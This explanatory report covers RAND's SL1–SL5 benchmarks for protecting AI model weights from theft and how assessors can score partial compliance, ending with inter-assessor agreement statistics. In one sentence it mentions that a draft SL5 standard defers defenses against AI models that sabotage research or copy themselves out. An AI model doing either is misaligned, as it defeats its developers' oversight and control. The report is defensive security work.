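# Scoring partial satisfaction of RAND's SL1–SL5 security levels for AI model weights

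## The five security levels and what they ask of a developer

Security levels SL1 to SL5 are five grades of protection against the theft of an AI model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. The research organization RAND set them out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), defining each level by the attackers a system should stop. RAND also gave each level a benchmark, a list of the measures it estimated to be the minimum needed to reach that level. Developers now cite the levels in their safety policies, and outsiders use them to compare companies. But RAND gave no rule for grading a developer that has only some of a level's measures, and any developer moving up the levels will spend a good deal of time in that position.

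### Why weights need protecting

Model weights cost far more to make than to use. Training a leading model takes vast amounts of computing and data, along with many algorithmic refinements. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the finished weights skips all of that. To run the model, the thief needs suitable hardware and the model's architecture (the structure that the weights fit into), which can perhaps be worked out from the weights themselves. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

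The stolen copy also runs without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and nobody can take it back. RAND counted one known case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

RAND's levels cover only theft, copying and mimicry of model weights. They don't cover sabotage of a model, misuse through its ordinary public interface, or the secrecy of training data and source code, so a high level is not evidence about any of those. The levels also don't apply to a model whose weights the developer has published, because guarding particular copies then achieves nothing.

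### How RAND built the levels

The RAND team interviewed 32 experts (the report's conclusion gives 31). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, six worked on information security in government and six in the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier companies, and two specialized in insider threats.

With their help, the team first sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Each class is defined by the people, time and money behind an operation and by what the attackers have at the start. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up on protecting research know-how, reprints the definitions in full.

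| Class | Roughly comparable to | Time and budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days, up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in information security | Several weeks, up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months, up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider has significant access |
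| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from a range of relevant professions | A year, up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top such institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years, up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access from decades of work |

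The steps between levels are uneven. The budget ceiling rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, tenfold from OC3 to OC4 and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. The level numbers are therefore ranks, and averaging them or reporting a developer at "SL3.5" treats unequal steps as equal.

Next the team compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways an attacker can advance toward the weights. They range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins. The team included a vector if there was evidence of successful real-world use, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to real but non-public cases. The experts then estimated how feasible each vector is for each class of attacker.

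RAND used those estimates to help place each measure in the lowest security level whose matching attackers can feasibly use the vector it counters. Eight of the vectors are likely out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a system built only to stop criminals and insiders can do without the measures specific to those vectors. RAND then revised the lists over repeated rounds with the experts, partly to account for interactions between measures and to add redundancy. It says it adapted the lists to feedback without a strict formula, so an assessor may not be able to trace every measure to one attack that it stops.

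### The levels themselves

RAND worded the definitions cautiously, and the caution is part of their meaning:

- **SL1** is a system that "can likely thwart amateur attempts" (OC1).
- **SL2** can likely thwart "most professional opportunistic efforts", where the attacks are untargeted or of moderate effort (OC2).
- **SL3** "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" (OC3).
- **SL4** can likely thwart "most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions" (OC4).
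- **SL5** "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the top institutions of that kind (OC5).

Under this wording, a system that fully meets SL4 will probably stop most, but not necessarily all, of the operations it faces. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 operations of that class a year. The SL5 wording is weaker, requiring only that a reasonable person could defend the claim that the system will stop most of the operations it faces.

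In practice, SL1 mostly means using modern commercial products and cloud providers properly. SL2 means applying industry best practice everywhere, but it does not cover insiders, whom RAND counts among the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 does cover them. The developer reduces the number of people who can access the weights, hardens the software they use to do it, and runs two independent layers of security. Because OC3, the attacker category for SL3, includes both employees and outside criminal groups, the SL3 benchmark contains every measure needed against either. At SL4, the developer no longer relies on software alone at critical points, but builds the limits into hardware and runs four independent layers of security. SL5 requires eight layers, and weights not in production use are kept on a network with no connection to the outside world.

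The benchmarks are cumulative. From SL2 upward, each one begins by requiring that the developer has implemented all the controls of the levels below. On a strict reading, a company that has SL4 hardware but is missing one SL1 password rule has not completed SL1 or any level above it.

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since presented a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities to run trained models, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn SL5 into requirements for data centers. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, doubted in May 2026 that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it had built prototype environments to measure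 how much isolation reduces productivity, and it planned to run models in isolated environments in the near future. These efforts are all some distance from a working SL5 system, but an assessor can no longer treat SL5 as purely hypothetical.

### Two meanings of "meeting SL3"

Someone who says a developer meets SL3 may mean that its systems would likely stop OC3 attackers, which is the definition of SL3, or that it has the measures in the SL3 benchmark. A score for partial satisfaction grades the developer against those measures, whose purpose is to stop the attackers.

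A developer with every SL3 measure in place can still lose its weights to a technique that no expert has yet described, and RAND assumes that such techniques exist. RAND also allows that a developer missing a measure may have achieved the same protection in another way.

Scoring the list of measures is still the practical choice, because the outcome is so hard to observe. A developer with no known breaches may still have been breached, since RAND notes that most of the advanced, persistent intrusions typical of state actors go undiscovered for years. Hired experts can provide more direct evidence by attacking the system and reporting how far they got, but they can rarely match a state agency's capabilities. An assessor can check the measures themselves by inspecting configurations, logs and contracts.

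A full score on a level's list is fairly good evidence of protection at SL2 but weaker evidence at SL4, because RAND's experts agreed less about the higher levels. They largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2. For SL3, some wanted slightly stricter or looser benchmarks, and some wanted a few measures added or removed. They disagreed about fundamentals for SL4 and SL5. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 list would already stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

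The experts agreed more about which measures belong on each list than about which contribute most to security. RAND's process therefore better supports checking whether a measure is present than deciding how many points it is worth.

### What RAND did and did not authorize

RAND wrote that the benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". It meant them to inform a security team's decisions, not override them, and expected to correct them over time. In its summary of the report's contributions, RAND repeated that the levels are "not meant to be used as a standard".

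RAND's concluding chapter is more encouraging about assessment. It states that the levels and benchmarks, together with the analysis of attackers, allow organizations "to concretely assess whether they roughly meet the threshold of a security level" and to choose their next steps. The two positions are compatible if an assessment reports the gaps it finds. RAND describes using the benchmark this way, to help reveal whether a developer "consistently falls short of experts' expectations" or has merely met similar goals a little differently. A certificate showing only "SL3" would go further than RAND's text supports.

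RAND never explains what it means by "roughly". It doesn't say what share of the measures would be enough, or name any measure whose absence would be disqualifying. Yet it plainly expected developers to meet some levels only partly. It generally advises bringing one level's controls to maturity before spending on the next, but says a developer that must climb several levels within a few years may need to start early on the slow items from higher levels. A developer that does so will have some SL4 measures in place while its SL3 list is still incomplete, and a scoring rule has to handle such cases.

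### How developers and outsiders use the levels

Developers have adopted the levels with their own hedges. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to security controls "generally aligned with" a RAND level. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, 2026, twice uses the phrase "roughly in line with RAND SL4", once for AI that could replace scarce experts in developing novel chemical or biological weapons and once for AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams.

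Both uses of "roughly SL4" appear in a column of recommendations for the whole industry, separate from the column for Anthropic's own plans, and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. Under the recommendations, security should match the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime, and developers inside such a regime would not have to count one another as threats. RAND's OC4 has no such exemption, so "roughly SL4" could mean somewhat less than RAND's SL4.

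Company security levels also do not correspond exactly to RAND's. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard has the same number as SL3, but since May 2025 Anthropic has excluded sophisticated insiders from its scope, whereas OC3 includes insiders as senior as a leading member of the research team. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added a parallel scale for algorithmic know-how and renamed the 2024 levels "weight SLs". In their view, a developer might reasonably hold level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how, so "SL4" alone is now ambiguous. Below, SL always refers to weights.

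Outside estimates of where the leading developers stand differ. AI Lab Watch, a website that grades AI companies on safety, guesses that they are at about SL2. A paper from July 2025 placed them below SL3, and a commentary from 2026 placed them broadly at SL3. The assessors may partly disagree about the facts, but different scoring rules alone could produce these estimates from identical evidence. A developer with all of SL2's measures and four fifths of SL3's is below SL3 if every measure must be present, at SL2 if only completed levels count, and broadly at SL3 if the assessor goes by the share of measures in place.

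### Who will need a score

Developers themselves will need a way to score partial satisfaction. Anthropic's current policy requires its periodic Risk Reports to discuss whether its models have crossed the thresholds in its industry recommendations and, where relevant, whether it believes it meets the corresponding standards. For two of the thresholds, that will likely mean deciding whether its security is roughly SL4. In some cases outside reviewers must then comment publicly on the reasoning, which will be hard if nobody has settled how far security can fall short of SL4 and still count as "roughly SL4".

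Audit laws will also create demand for scoring partial satisfaction. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026). If a developer's safety framework cites a RAND level, an auditor checking compliance will have to decide how many measures the developer can lack and still count as "generally aligned" with that level. Federal rules could add to this demand. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, makes testing and auditing one of five principles for legislation on frontier AI.

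In a separate report on how high-risk sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care enforce security standards, RAND identifies four foundations of a working regime: capable institutions, security requirements, compliance verification and enforcement. The 2024 benchmarks can serve as a first draft of the requirements. Verification needs measures that two assessors would interpret the same way, and RAND's are often worded too broadly for that.

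## Turning RAND's benchmarks into a list an assessor can check

RAND presents each benchmark twice, first as a table of short labels and then in an appendix that describes every measure in anywhere from one line to a page. An assessor should work from the appendix because some labels leave out requirements. For example, one SL3 label allows authorized users to interact with the weights only through software that reduces the risk of illegitimate copying. Under the same label, the appendix also requires several people, including a key executive, to approve each deliberate copy of the full weights.

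Each measure becomes one or more items, which are statements an assessor can judge against evidence. SL3 is a good example because most of the difficulties appear in its list.

### Counting and splitting the measures

RAND's SL3 table has 40 measures, plus an opening entry that requires everything from SL1 and SL2. SL1 has 26 measures and SL2 has 40, so a complete SL3 list starts at 106. The assessor needs to expand the opening entry before scoring. Suppose two developers meet all 40 SL3 measures, but one lacks a single earlier measure and the other lacks thirty. If the opening entry counts as one line, both score 40 out of 41. On the expanded list, they score 105 and 76 out of 106.

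Several of the 40 measures combine more than one requirement. The table below splits four of them, using the appendix. Red-teaming means having experts attack the system to find its weaknesses.

| SL3 measure | Parts in the appendix | Lines | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced red-teaming | Elite outside team; substantial funding; access to design and code; employee credentials, to test insider threats; further access on request; special attention to the weight interface and its authentication | 1 | 6 |
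| Insider threat program | Background checks for all employees; extensive screening every six months for those with sensitive access; training and tools for reporting suspicious activity; awareness of the consequences of a breach | 1 | 4 |
| Protocols for sensitive interactions | Ceilings of 100, 50 and 20 people on three kinds of access; no third-party access; no persistent access; two-person approval of sensitive code; security review | 1 | 7 |
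| Software interface to the weights | Restricted interface; approval for full copies | 1 | 2 |
| The other 36 measures | Not split | 36 | 36 |
| **Total** | | **40** | **55** |

The total depends on how finely the assessor splits the measures. The measure on blocking malicious queries includes five things to watch for, and splitting that one too would bring the total to 59.

Splitting measures into separate items changes the score even when the facts stay the same. A developer that has everything new at SL3 except an insider threat program and advanced red-teaming has 38 of 40 measures, or 95 percent, but only 45 of 55 items, or 82 percent. Splitting can also help a developer. If its red team had everything except access to the source code, the developer would fail the red-teaming measure scored as a single line, but meet five of its six items if the assessor split it.

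An assessor can split a measure wherever a developer could have one part without another, and keep alternatives together as one item. For example, RAND offers three designs for the interface to the weights, and each interface needs only one of them, so listing them as three items would penalize a developer for not using all three. The list should leave out suggestions, such as the further reading recommended at the end of the insider threat entry, because not following them isn't a security gap. Each item should keep the label of the measure it came from, so that a reader can still count by measure.

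### Measures that import whole standards

Some measures refer to an entire outside document. SL3 includes the measures in NIST SP 800-171 "or equivalent". This standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers how contractors protect sensitive government information. The revision RAND cites has 110 requirements, which together take up one line of the SL3 table. Honeypots, decoy systems that alert the security team when an intruder touches them, also get one line, although RAND notes that many experts believe they are ineffective.

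Suppose one developer lacks ten of the 110 requirements in NIST SP 800-171 and another lacks only honeypots. Counted by line, each has 39 of the 40 SL3 measures. If the assessor lists the 110 requirements separately, the list grows to 149 lines and the two developers score 139 and 148. The standard's share of the total rises from 2.5 percent to 74 percent. The first percentage comes from the layout of RAND's table and the second from the layout of NIST's document, and neither reflects a judgment about how much the standard contributes to security.

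NIST SP 800-171 is the clearest case, but every level imports something:

| Level | Main outside documents |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Zero Trust Maturity Model, "Traditional" stage |
| SL2 | Zero Trust Maturity Model, "Initial" stage; NIST's Secure Software Development Framework |
| SL3 | Zero Trust Maturity Model, "Advanced" stage; NIST SP 800-171 or equivalent; CMMC 2.0 Level 3; two US government guides on insider threats |
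| SL4 | Zero Trust Maturity Model, "Optimal" stage; FedRAMP High; SLSA Level 3; US policies on insider threats and on the reliability of nuclear weapons personnel |
| SL5 | Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information |

The Zero Trust Maturity Model, from the US civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, grades how far an organization has moved toward checking every access request instead of trusting whatever is already inside its network. FedRAMP is the US government's program for assessing cloud products. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for verifying how software was built.

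These documents overlap. CMMC, the US defense department's certification program, checks contractors against NIST SP 800-171 and related requirements, so an assessor who splits both SL3 lines into individual requirements will count some gaps twice. RAND also expected overlap with its own lists. Where an earlier benchmark contains a measure at least as strict as a NIST requirement, the developer needs that measure at the earlier level. An assessor can list each duplicate once, at the lowest level where it appears. RAND labeled the CMMC line "future implementation" because the department was still defining CMMC's Level 3 requirements in 2024. The department has since finalized them, so the line now belongs on the list.

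A developer doesn't need the certificates that go with these standards. RAND says it cites CMMC for its security measures, not its assessment process, and that a developer can match FedRAMP High without being certified. A certificate is still useful evidence if it covers the systems that hold the weights. A developer could have one for a customer-facing cloud service but never have had an outside review of its research cluster.

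The SLSA line at SL4 creates a different counting problem because it applies to all software in use, so the number of checks depends on how much software the developer runs. RAND warns that a program can satisfy SLSA while relying on components that don't, so someone has to verify its full dependency tree separately.

The simplest remedy is to give each imported standard its own sub-list and result, such as "100 of 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171, Revision 2". The overall list then has one line for the standard, which refers readers to the sub-list for details. An assessor could score the NIST SP 800-171 sub-list with the US Defense Department's existing point system.

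### Which systems, copies and companies the list covers

An assessor has to check each item against particular systems, because an item can be true of one system and not another. RAND considered five environments where a developer needs to protect its models: training, research on trained models, internal deployment, public deployment through an API (an interface that lets outside software send queries to the model), and on-premises deployment, where another organization runs the model. Its benchmarks do not list items separately for each environment, so the assessor has to decide where each item applies.

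That decision can turn a fail into a pass. A developer's public API might accept and return text while its researchers load the full weights into their debugging tools. RAND notes that many existing workflows, including those that use popular software for debugging and interpretability research (the study of a model's inner workings), give this kind of full access and so fail the SL3 interface measure. An assessor who examines only the public API will mark the item as met, even though a thief would target the researchers' copy. The measure covers all interfaces to all copies, so an assessor who examines all five environments will mark it as unmet.

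The scope also needs to cover every copy of the weights. RAND points out that one poorly protected copy is enough for a theft, however good the rest of the system is. Its measure on tracking copies already applies to all of them at SL2, including those that researchers have moved to another server. RAND also advises planning for thieves who take only four bits of each weight, because such versions still perform decently, and adds that for some model designs even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. A scope limited to "production weights at full precision" would miss both the extra copies and these reduced versions.

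The boundary also has to take in other companies:

- **Cloud providers.** At SL2, storing weights in a standard cloud provider's data centers automatically satisfies the requirement for guarded data centers. At SL3, a developer that uses the cloud needs a network dedicated to sensitive data, and the machines holding the weights cannot be shared with other organizations. At SL4, RAND rules out any cloud arrangement in which the developer's hardware does not have at least a separate room.
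- **Suppliers.** At SL3, any supplier whose employees, code or services could reach sensitive material needs security commensurate with the developer's own. That one line could require an assessment of each such supplier.
- **On-premises customers.** SL3 bars third-party services from access to the weights. A customer that hosts the model must therefore be able to run it without being able to read the weights, and the assessor will need evidence from the customer's site.

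A developer may have good reasons to begin with a narrow scope, for example to assess a new data center before moving weights there. The list should then name the environments, copies and companies left out, so that nobody takes a result for one data center to cover the whole developer.

### When a later measure replaces an earlier one

Because the benchmarks are cumulative, a complete SL3 list contains several versions of the same rule. Software updates show why an assessor can't just keep the newest. RAND gives these deadlines, offering those for SL2 and SL3 as examples:

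| Level | Updates covered | Staff devices | Production systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Software updates | Two weeks | Two weeks, or a month if there is substantial difficulty or risk |
| SL2 | Security updates | 7 days | 21 days |
| SL3 | Critical security updates | 2 days | 7 days |

The SL3 deadlines apply only to critical security updates. The SL2 deadlines still cover other security updates, and the SL1 deadline covers ordinary updates, so an assessor who deletes the first two rows leaves most updates with no deadline. The SL1 and SL2 rows also conflict in one case. A developer that takes 20 days to install a security update on a production system, with no special difficulty, is within the SL2 limit but over the SL1 limit. RAND doesn't say which prevails, but SL1's two weeks is the safer reading because a developer at SL2 must still satisfy SL1.

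The Zero Trust Maturity Model is easier to handle. Each level requires "at least" a given stage, so the SL3 line replaces the two before it. A developer at the "Initial" stage would meet two of the three lines if the assessor kept them all, but would not meet the SL3 line if the assessor kept only that one. Keeping only the SL3 line is better for an SL3 assessment, because the developer has one zero-trust program and it falls short of what SL3 requires. The assessor should still keep the earlier version for judging SL2.

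A measure from a lower level occasionally conflicts with one from a higher level. Under SL1, the developer stores weights primarily with standard cloud providers, whose data centers have guards. SL3 calls for something more secure than a standard cloud network, and RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot meet SL4's storage requirements. If the SL1 measure is read literally, a developer that improves its security by moving its weights into its own heavily guarded facility would drop below SL1. The assessor should retire the SL1 line once the stricter storage and physical measures are in place, and note the reason.

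### Measures that do not apply and measures nobody sells

RAND marks SL3's secure cloud network "if applicable". If a developer keeps no weights in the cloud, the assessor should remove it from the total, leaving 39 SL3 measures. Marking it as met would give the developer credit for a safeguard it doesn't have.

A measure that nobody can buy yet needs different treatment, because the risk it addresses still exists. At SL5, RAND expects every production deployment to keep its weights inside a specialized hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses a secret without releasing it. In 2024 RAND knew of no such module built for AI models. The same benchmark allows weights to be stored on a completely isolated network instead, which RAND expected training and much research to use. A developer might therefore satisfy the SL5 storage measure for training well before it could for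 its public API.

The treatment of unavailable measures can change an SL5 score substantially because SL5 adds only 17 measures to the earlier levels. Suppose three of them are unavailable and a developer has ten of the other 14. The developer scores 76 percent if the assessor counts the unavailable measures as met, 71 percent if the assessor removes them, and 59 percent if the assessor counts them as gaps. The lowest figure best reflects the risk of theft, since an attacker can exploit a missing protection whether or not anyone sells it. The assessor can use a separate label, such as "unmet: not available", to show that the developer could not have fixed the gap by spending more.

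Availability is also hard to establish. RAND includes confidential computing at SL4 "when available". The technique processes data inside a protected area of a chip that the rest of the machine cannot read, and RAND adds that this area must resist physical attack. Chips with confidential computing are on sale, but the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* reports that, as of March 2026, vendors still excluded physical attacks from the threats they designed for. The assessor should therefore check products against RAND's conditions rather than rely on the label "confidential computing".

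Announcements need the same scrutiny. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest. The scheme's public demonstration used synthetic evidence and no real chips, which is not enough to reclassify a measure from unavailable to available.

One SL5 requirement cannot be met as written. RAND calls for the module's enclosure to conform to "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6", but FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules, has only four levels. An assessor will have to choose a substitute and disclose the choice.

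### The draft standard for SL5

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* does some of this conversion for the top level. Its first version, from March 2026, contains 43 controls in ten families, from access control to supply chains. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the goal is for US AI developers to be able to activate SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. The task force is a nonprofit project whose participants include AI developers, data center operators, chip providers and government representatives.

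The standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, NIST's general catalog of security controls. An overlay keeps the catalog's wording, fills in some of its blanks and adds guidance. For example, one NIST control requires vestibules with interlocking doors at locations that each organization defines. The overlay specifies every entrance to and exit from a "Red Zone", a hardened area where staff may handle protected information. An assessor can check that by walking around the building. RAND's nearest SL5 measure calls for "increased significant guarding" compared with SL4, with multiple armed guards and digital security systems.

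RAND's benchmarks are sometimes more precise than the overlay. RAND allows no more than 50 gigabytes of data a month to leave the isolated network. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* also requires a physical cap on data leaving the systems that hold weights, but leaves the threshold as an open question. Where the overlay leaves a value blank, each organization chooses its own, so two developers could satisfy the same control to very different degrees. The overlay imports outside standards too. For ten of the 43 controls, the added guidance begins with an instruction to apply NIST SP 800-161, a separate document on supply chain risk.

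A developer with all 43 controls would still be well short of SL5, because the first version includes only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. It leaves most controls from existing high-security baselines to later revisions, along with defenses against AI models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out. Its construction rules for secure facilities have no direct equivalent in NIST's catalog, so they are in a separate chapter and a score out of 43 doesn't include them.

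NIST's AI overlays also depend on a baseline. In an outline for one of them, NIST (2026) assumes that the organization has already implemented the moderate baseline from NIST's general catalog, and asks for feedback on that assumption.

The overlay covers fewer environments than RAND does, but more assets and threats. Its isolated network supports development, training and internal deployment, which leaves out two of RAND's five environments, the public API and on-premises use. It protects research secrets as well as weights, and guards against sabotage as well as theft. Five of its controls deal mainly with screening incoming data for material meant to corrupt or manipulate a model. A developer that lacks those five has gaps under the overlay, but not necessarily under RAND's SL5.

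Like RAND's report, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has no rule for partial implementation. NIST's AI overlays are more permissive, letting organizations adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as apply to them. A developer assessed against such a selection could reach 100 percent by choosing only the controls it already has. The SL5 standard has the developer's own chief security officer or a site security manager accredit each facility, and it lists as an open question whether that kind of self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

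## Loose wording and disagreement between assessors

How much assessors disagree about what a developer has in place depends largely on the wording of RAND's measures. Some are worded loosely enough that two careful assessors could see the same evidence and reach opposite results, while others leave almost no room for disagreement.

### How RAND words its measures

| Wording | Examples | What assessors can dispute |
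|---|---|---|
| Numerical limit | SL3: at most 100 people with output-limited access, at most 20 able to copy the weights | Whom to count |
| Number given as an example | SL3: sweeps for unauthorized devices "routinely (e.g., monthly)" | Whether the number is binding |
| Bare adjective | SL3: "substantial funding" for red-teaming, "effective honeypots"; SL4: "significant investment" in advanced security systems | How much is enough |
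| Judgment about people | SL3: an "elite external team" | Whose record qualifies |
| Condition | SL3: enforcing security policies through code "whenever feasible" | Who decides what is feasible |
| Reference that nobody can meet | SL5: "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6" | What to use instead |

When a requirement sets a numerical limit, assessors are left to disagree mainly about whom to count. For example, SL3 limits how many people can have output-limited access, which lets them run their own code on the weights but restricts how much data they can take out. A developer that gives 130 people this access fails the limit, whatever the assessor thinks of it. But the assessor still has to decide whether to count people whose permission has lapsed but who can renew it on request. Similarly, the SL3 security team must have at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the organization's headcount, whichever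 is larger, and RAND doesn't say whether contractors count toward either figure.

Numbers given only as examples are sometimes the only clear difference between two levels. A developer is expected to keep software "reasonably" up to date at SL2 and "aggressively" up to date at SL3. Without the example deadlines, an assessor would have to guess how quickly each level requires updates. It therefore makes sense to treat an example figure as the requirement unless there is a recorded reason to depart from it.

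However, some of RAND's examples conflict. One of the SL3 designs for research access caps total output, for example at less than 1 percent of the size of the weights per year. But RAND also suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. Together, those accounts could extract 600 gigabytes a year, which is 60 percent of a one-terabyte model and 60 times what the 1 percent cap allows. An assessor who checked only the quotas could pass such a system. The cap is the safer test, particularly since RAND advises assuming that a useful copy is at most a tenth of the size of the full weights.

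When a requirement gives only an adjective, the assessor has no figure to adopt. Requirements about people are even harder to judge, because the evidence is résumés and past work, much of it confidential. RAND says an elite team can effectively simulate an attacker with the relevant capabilities. Its members will "commonly (although not necessarily)" have backgrounds in leading offensive security groups and a proven record of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A team without those backgrounds could still qualify, so the assessor can't simply check for them.

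Conditions such as "whenever feasible" are hard to assess because the developer usually knows best what is feasible on its own systems but also benefits from saying that something isn't. An assessor can ask for a written explanation of each exception and check whether comparable organizations have done what the developer says is infeasible.

RAND's reference to "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6" is an error, since the standard, NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules*, stops at Level 4. RAND revised its report in June 2024, partly to correct formatting, but the error remains. One assessor might mark the item as unmet for every developer because Level 6 doesn't exist, while another might read it as Level 4.

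Level 4 is the more useful reading, but only as a minimum. NIST's standard covers systems that protect sensitive but unclassified information, while SL5 is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND warned that conforming to the standard might not be enough and recommended specialized guidance from national security agencies. So an assessor could write two items, one requiring a Level 4 enclosure and one requiring the developer to obtain and follow that guidance.

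### What RAND's experts disagreed about

Assessors also have their own views of what good security requires. Even RAND's experts agreed less about the higher levels, and the most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those likely to harm productivity, collaboration and company culture.

The experts' estimates were similar for ordinary digital attacks, such as exploiting unpatched software, but varied widely for physical break-ins, compromised suppliers, human spies and side-channel attacks (which extract secrets from signals such as a device's electromagnetic emissions). The experts also agreed more about what less capable attackers could do than about what state agencies could do.

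Two assessors can still agree on whether a measure is in place. That depends on whether the wording leaves room for their opinions, and two of the experts' disputes illustrate the difference. The first was about how many people should have access to the weights. Some experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number fell sharply, for example to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND set definite ceilings, so assessors on either side of that argument would count the same people and get the same answer.

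Experts also disagreed about limiting the rate at which data can leave systems with access to the weights. Some called this an incredibly useful tool with little disruption to legitimate users, while others thought it both ineffective and very disruptive. RAND settled on a limit of "a certain portion" of the size of the weights per year, gave 5 percent as an example, and said that setting the threshold more accurately would take more research. At SL4, an assessor who considers rate limits vital could insist on 1 percent, while one who considers them pointless could accept 20 percent.

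### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two assessors give the same answer. It can mislead when a developer meets most of the list, because two people who each mark most items as met will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this.

Suppose two assessors judge the same 40 items:

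| | Second assessor: met | Second assessor: unmet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First assessor: met** | 28 | 5 | 33 |
| **First assessor: unmet** | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| **Total** | 31 | 9 | 40 |

The two assessors agree on 32 of the 40 items, or 80 percent. They would agree on many items even if each kept the same number of "met" and "unmet" marks but assigned them at random. The first marks 82.5 percent of items as met and the second 77.5 percent, so by chance both would mark 0.825 × 0.775 = 63.9 percent of items as met and 0.175 × 0.225 = 3.9 percent as unmet. Chance alone would therefore produce agreement on about 67.9 percent of items.

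Kappa compares the agreement beyond chance with the most that was possible:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

= (0.800 − 0.679) / (1 − 0.679) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. These assessors achieved a little over a third of the possible agreement beyond chance.

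Whether 0.38 is acceptable depends on the scale used. El Emam (1998) compared several in *Benchmarking Kappa for Software Process Assessment Reliability Studies*. In the best known, Landis and Koch called values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", though they conceded that the boundaries were arbitrary. Fleiss called anything under 0.40 "poor", and another author wanted values above 0.6.

The two assessors in the table disagree on eight of the 40 items, even though their totals are close. The first would report that the developer meets 33 items and the second would report 31. Of the 12 items that at least one assessor marked as unmet, both marked only four, so a developer asking what to fix would get two rather different lists.

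Kappa depends on how many items the developer meets as well as on how consistent the assessors are. If the two had agreed on 16 met and 16 unmet items and disagreed on the other eight, with each assessor marking four of those as met, their agreement would still be 80 percent, but chance agreement would fall to 50 percent and kappa would rise to 0.60. If both assessors marked every item as met, kappa would be undefined, because the formula would divide zero by zero.

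Kappa also reflects little of the direction of disagreement. In the example, the disagreements split five to three, so neither assessor looks much stricter than the other. If the first assessor had been more lenient on all eight, kappa would be almost the same, at 0.41, but the remedy would then be to find out why that assessor is so lenient. An assessment report should therefore give the full table along with kappa.

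Agreement also does not guarantee accuracy. Two assessors who both mark the "Level 6" item as unmet agree without having learned anything about the enclosure.

### What studies of assessors have found

Software process assessment resembles scoring a RAND benchmark. Trained assessors interview staff, read documents and rate how well an organization carries out a list of practices. In the 1990s, an international project called the SPICE trials tested a draft standard for such assessments. Assessors rated practices on a four-point scale from "not adequate" to "fully adequate".

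El Emam combined four studies of agreement between assessors from the trials. In each, two or three professional assessors attended the same interviews and examined the same documents, then rated the practices independently before meeting to agree on a final rating. The studies produced 70 usable values of kappa, each for one process in one project, from 19 projects at seven European organizations. The median was 0.62, and the middle half of the values ranged from about 0.44 to about 0.78.

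By that standard, the two assessors in the example would be in the bottom quarter, where El Emam advised considering a change of method. The comparison is rough because kappa can behave differently on a four-point scale than on a choice between met and unmet. The SPICE figures may also overstate the reliability of a whole assessment, because assessors in those studies saw the same evidence. The studies therefore didn't measure the disagreement that arises when two people ask different questions or request different documents.

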